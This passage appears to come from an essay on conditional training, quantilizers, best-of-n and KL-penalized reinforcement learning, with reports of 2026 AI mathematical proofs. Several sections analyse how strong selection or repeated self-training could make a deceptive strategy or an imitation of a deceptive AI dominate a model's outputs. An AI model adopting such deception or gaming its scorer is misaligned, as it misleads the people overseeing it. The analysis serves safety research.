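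Labels can generalise more usefully across subjects. A model may write a good essay on plumbing even if no plumbing essay in its training data earned the top grade, by applying what it learned from top-graded essays on other subjects. The mixed results of asking for record scores suggest that models are less reliable at surpassing the best examples across all subjects.

A model that goes beyond its examples is no longer doing exact conditioning, so neither the 1/q limit nor Taylor's bound on hidden costs applies.

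### A base distribution that improves

The argument also assumes that the base distribution is fixed, but models can add to their own training data. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a forum post, describes return-conditioned learning in a loop. The model first learns from human attempts, and the user asks for a reward at the 95th percentile. Adding the model's attempts to the training data then raises the 95th percentile, so the user next asks for a higher reward. According to the post, the model could not do much better than the best people without this feedback.

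The gains can compound over rounds, as they can in RECAP. If each round trained only on the previous round's outputs, asking for the top 5% would raise the limit 20-fold per round, to more than 10^30 after 24 rounds. In practice, progress stops when the model no longer produces anything better than its usual outputs, or when the scorer can no longer detect the improvement.

This answers the claim that some outputs must stay improbable, but it also supports the conclusion that strong optimization is needed somewhere, in this case from applying a scorer many times.

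The base distribution could also improve without planned rounds, as models write more of the text on the web. A model trained on an unselected sample of its predecessor's outputs can at best match its predecessor's distribution. The distribution improves only if people publish the better outputs and discard the rest. If they publish the best of every ten drafts, each generation of models can be at most ten times as likely as the last to produce an excellent output.

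### The mathematical proofs of 2026

AI systems have now produced the kind of result that is extremely improbable according to the argument, though their developers have disclosed only part of the training process.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most experts had agreed with Erdős for eight decades, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no added machinery for searching proof strategies. By that description, the proof did not require an optimizer built for mathematics. But the model could still have had a great deal of reinforcement learning on other tasks, so we don't know how much selection took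 place in training.

The September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, involved a very large search. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents. The agents took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

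If the agents had used those tokens to write independent proofs of 100,000 tokens each, they would have made 1.3 million attempts. That is enough to find a proof the model writes about once in a million tries, but not one it writes once in 10^30. Either the model was already far better at mathematics than the web text it learned from, or the agents succeeded by building on one another's partial results. They exchanged 2.7 million messages, so building on one another's work probably explains at least part of their success.

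A month later, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI attributes them to an internal frontier model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI lists 63% of the results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems it tried. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens.

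Solving an open problem was therefore no longer extremely improbable for this model. This is strong evidence that a base distribution can improve until each request needs only modest selection. The remaining question is how the model became so good, because "internal frontier model" could describe a system trained with reinforcement learning, quality labels or both.

The work of human experts may also have entered the training data. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. In the statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI says it is unlikely that de-identified data from their sessions helped improve its models, but does not rule it out.

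In November, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean, and Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) gives Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A person chose the direction and programs checked the steps, so much of the selection took place outside the model.

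### Whether power and danger rise together

If strong selection is needed at some point, it matters whether some ways of applying it are safer than others. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn argues that quantilizers offer little advantage, because whatever makes them more powerful also makes them more dangerous.

Jermyn starts with a model that has learned how good people attempt a task. A single output is about as capable and as safe as the work of a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry.

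If the user asks for a more capable author, the model might imitate a brilliant biologist, who is more likely to make a discovery but also more likely to invent something with terrible side effects, such as a technology that makes engineered pandemics easier. The user can also draw many samples and keep the best. This might produce the same biologist's best insight, but also might produce an imitation of a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. Stronger selection moves the outputs further from the ordinary behaviour that made the model seem safe.

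Suppose one output in a billion is a breakthrough, and one in 100 billion is a catastrophe that scores just as well. Among the top millionth of outputs, 0.1% are breakthroughs and 0.001% are catastrophes. Among the top billionth, about 99% are breakthroughs and 1% are catastrophes. Both cases have one catastrophe for every 100 breakthroughs, so a user who wants ten breakthroughs faces about the same total risk with the milder selection, spread over more attempts.

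This supports Jermyn's case as long as dangerous outputs score as well as useful ones. If the labeller can recognise dangerous outputs and gives them low scores, stricter selection makes the outputs safer as well as more capable. If catastrophic outputs score higher than breakthroughs, stricter selection eventually leaves mostly catastrophic ones.

One reply in the discussion is that Jermyn makes the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search for the highest score without restriction, not safer than the model they sample from. MIRI gives the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market even if that causes a crash. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagines a system that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A quantilizer that chooses among things traders or mathematicians actually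 do would very rarely do either. The reply makes this claim only for cases where the base distribution is safe and the task needs little selection, which excludes many tasks for which people would want strong optimization.

The same commenter expects the statistical trade-off to matter less than a base distribution that is unsafe from the start. For example, a prompt that describes the author as a good person also fits people who wrongly believe they are good. If one imitated author in a hundred is malicious, the danger is substantial before any selection begins. The commenter also suggests that developers could avoid the compute needed to draw many samples by training a second model on the selected outputs.

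Another participant suggested raising the standard gradually. The user would keep asking for fairly good biology research, and what counted as "fairly good" would rise as the model's own work entered the training data. Jermyn agreed that this might avoid a sudden jump to imitating a deceptive AI, but thought there could easily be a continuous path from an average person to a very dangerous system.

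### What the cost bound leaves out

Taylor's bound is a multiple of the expected harm under the base distribution, so it is useful only if developers know that this harm is small. One commenter on Jermyn's post pointed out that the guarantee disappears if hidden harms have no upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. A single output with enormous consequences could dominate the expected harm even if it almost never occurs.

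The bound also does not cover harm that optimized data added to the base. Suppose a harmful shortcut appears in one in a million human recordings. Developers then train specialist robots by reinforcement learning, and 1% of the specialists' attempts use the shortcut because it scores well. If a tenth of the new training data comes from the specialists, the shortcut appears in about one recording in 1,000. Conditioning on a label for the top 10% of recordings could raise this to 1%.

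The final rate is only ten times the rate in the new training data, consistent with the bound. But it is 10,000 times the rate in the human recordings, the data people had reason to trust. The other factor of 1,000 came from the specialists' data, before anyone applied the label.

Feeding a model's own outputs back into training weakens the guarantee in the same way. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* warns that, after enough rounds, the model could treat breaking vases or deceiving people as normal and rewarding. The post suggests that such behaviour would be rare at first, giving people time to notice and respond.

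A deceptive strategy may take over within a few rounds of training. Suppose it starts at one output in a million and earns the highest score. If the model is asked for top 5% outputs in each round and then trained only on the results, the strategy can reach 0.8% of outputs after three rounds, 16% after four and all of them after five. The post proposes always drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human examples. In this calculation, that delays the takeover by only one round, because asking for the top 5% still selects for the strategy in the other half.

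Asking for a fixed score instead of a percentile would help more. Once most outputs reached that score, asking for it would no longer favour better ones, so both the pressure towards new strategies and the gain in ability would fade.

### Comparison with best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty differ from conditional training in how much compute they use and how far they can shift the model's outputs.

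| Method | Cost before use | Cost per request | Largest rise in any output's probability | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Label the collection and train | One output | 1/q | Labels and labelled documents |
| Best-of-n | Obtain a judge | n outputs and n judgements | n times | Every candidate and its score |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Obtain a judge, then sample, score and update many times | One output | e^(1/β), for rewards from 0 to 1 | Scored attempts and the final model's behaviour |

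The limits in the table assume that conditional training and reinforcement learning reach their ideal distributions.

Best-of-n is the easiest method to start and stop because it leaves the model unchanged. But it requires extra samples, which conditional training does not, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each additional sample brings a smaller improvement. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 samples is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above.

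More samples can also make a wrong answer more likely to get through. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) analyses this for difficult prompts, where good candidates are scarce. If every candidate is bad and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 10% with ten samples and 63% with a hundred. The paper proposes thresholds that adapt during sampling to control this risk. A labeller can also mistake bad documents for good ones, but developers can measure how often this happens before training by checking a sample of the labelled documents.

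Reinforcement learning has the highest limit. With a reward of 1 for a certain proof and 0 for everything else, the ideal solution at a β of about 0.0145 would make a proof with a base probability of one in 10^30 account for half of all outputs. But training uses only the attempts the model actually makes, and the model would almost certainly never produce the proof, so there would be nothing to reward. In practice, reinforcement learning needs partial credit or a series of easier problems to improve the model gradually, as repeated rounds of conditional training do.

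Conditioning can reproduce the ideal result of this kind of reinforcement learning if the data already contain the full range of scores. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* explains how. A program picks the score to request at random, rather than always requesting the highest, with a probability proportional to the score's frequency in the data times e^(score/β). Suppose 90% of documents score 0, 9% score 1 and 1% score 2. With a β of 0.5, the program requests those scores 43%, 31% and 26% of the time. It never requests a score of 3, because that score never appears in the data. Reinforcement learning could still reach a score of 3 if the model happened to produce it in a new attempt.

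The methods also require different abilities from people. According to the same post, learning from demonstrations requires people who can show a safe way of doing the task, even if they do it badly. They can do this for running a kitchen, but perhaps not for managing a complicated power grid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback requires only that people can judge the results. However, a robot that learns from recordings cannot break anything during training, because it takes no actions.

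A KL penalty protects less against rare disasters than a label with the same selection pressure. The penalty limits the average change across outputs, so one output can become vastly more likely while the others hardly change. For example, an output's probability can rise 100,000-fold, from one in a million to 10%, with a KL divergence of 1.06 nats. A label that produces the same divergence covers about 35% of the data and can make no output more than 2.9 times as likely. For developers worried about a rare but terrible output, q or n is therefore more informative than the KL divergence, provided they trust the distribution they started with.
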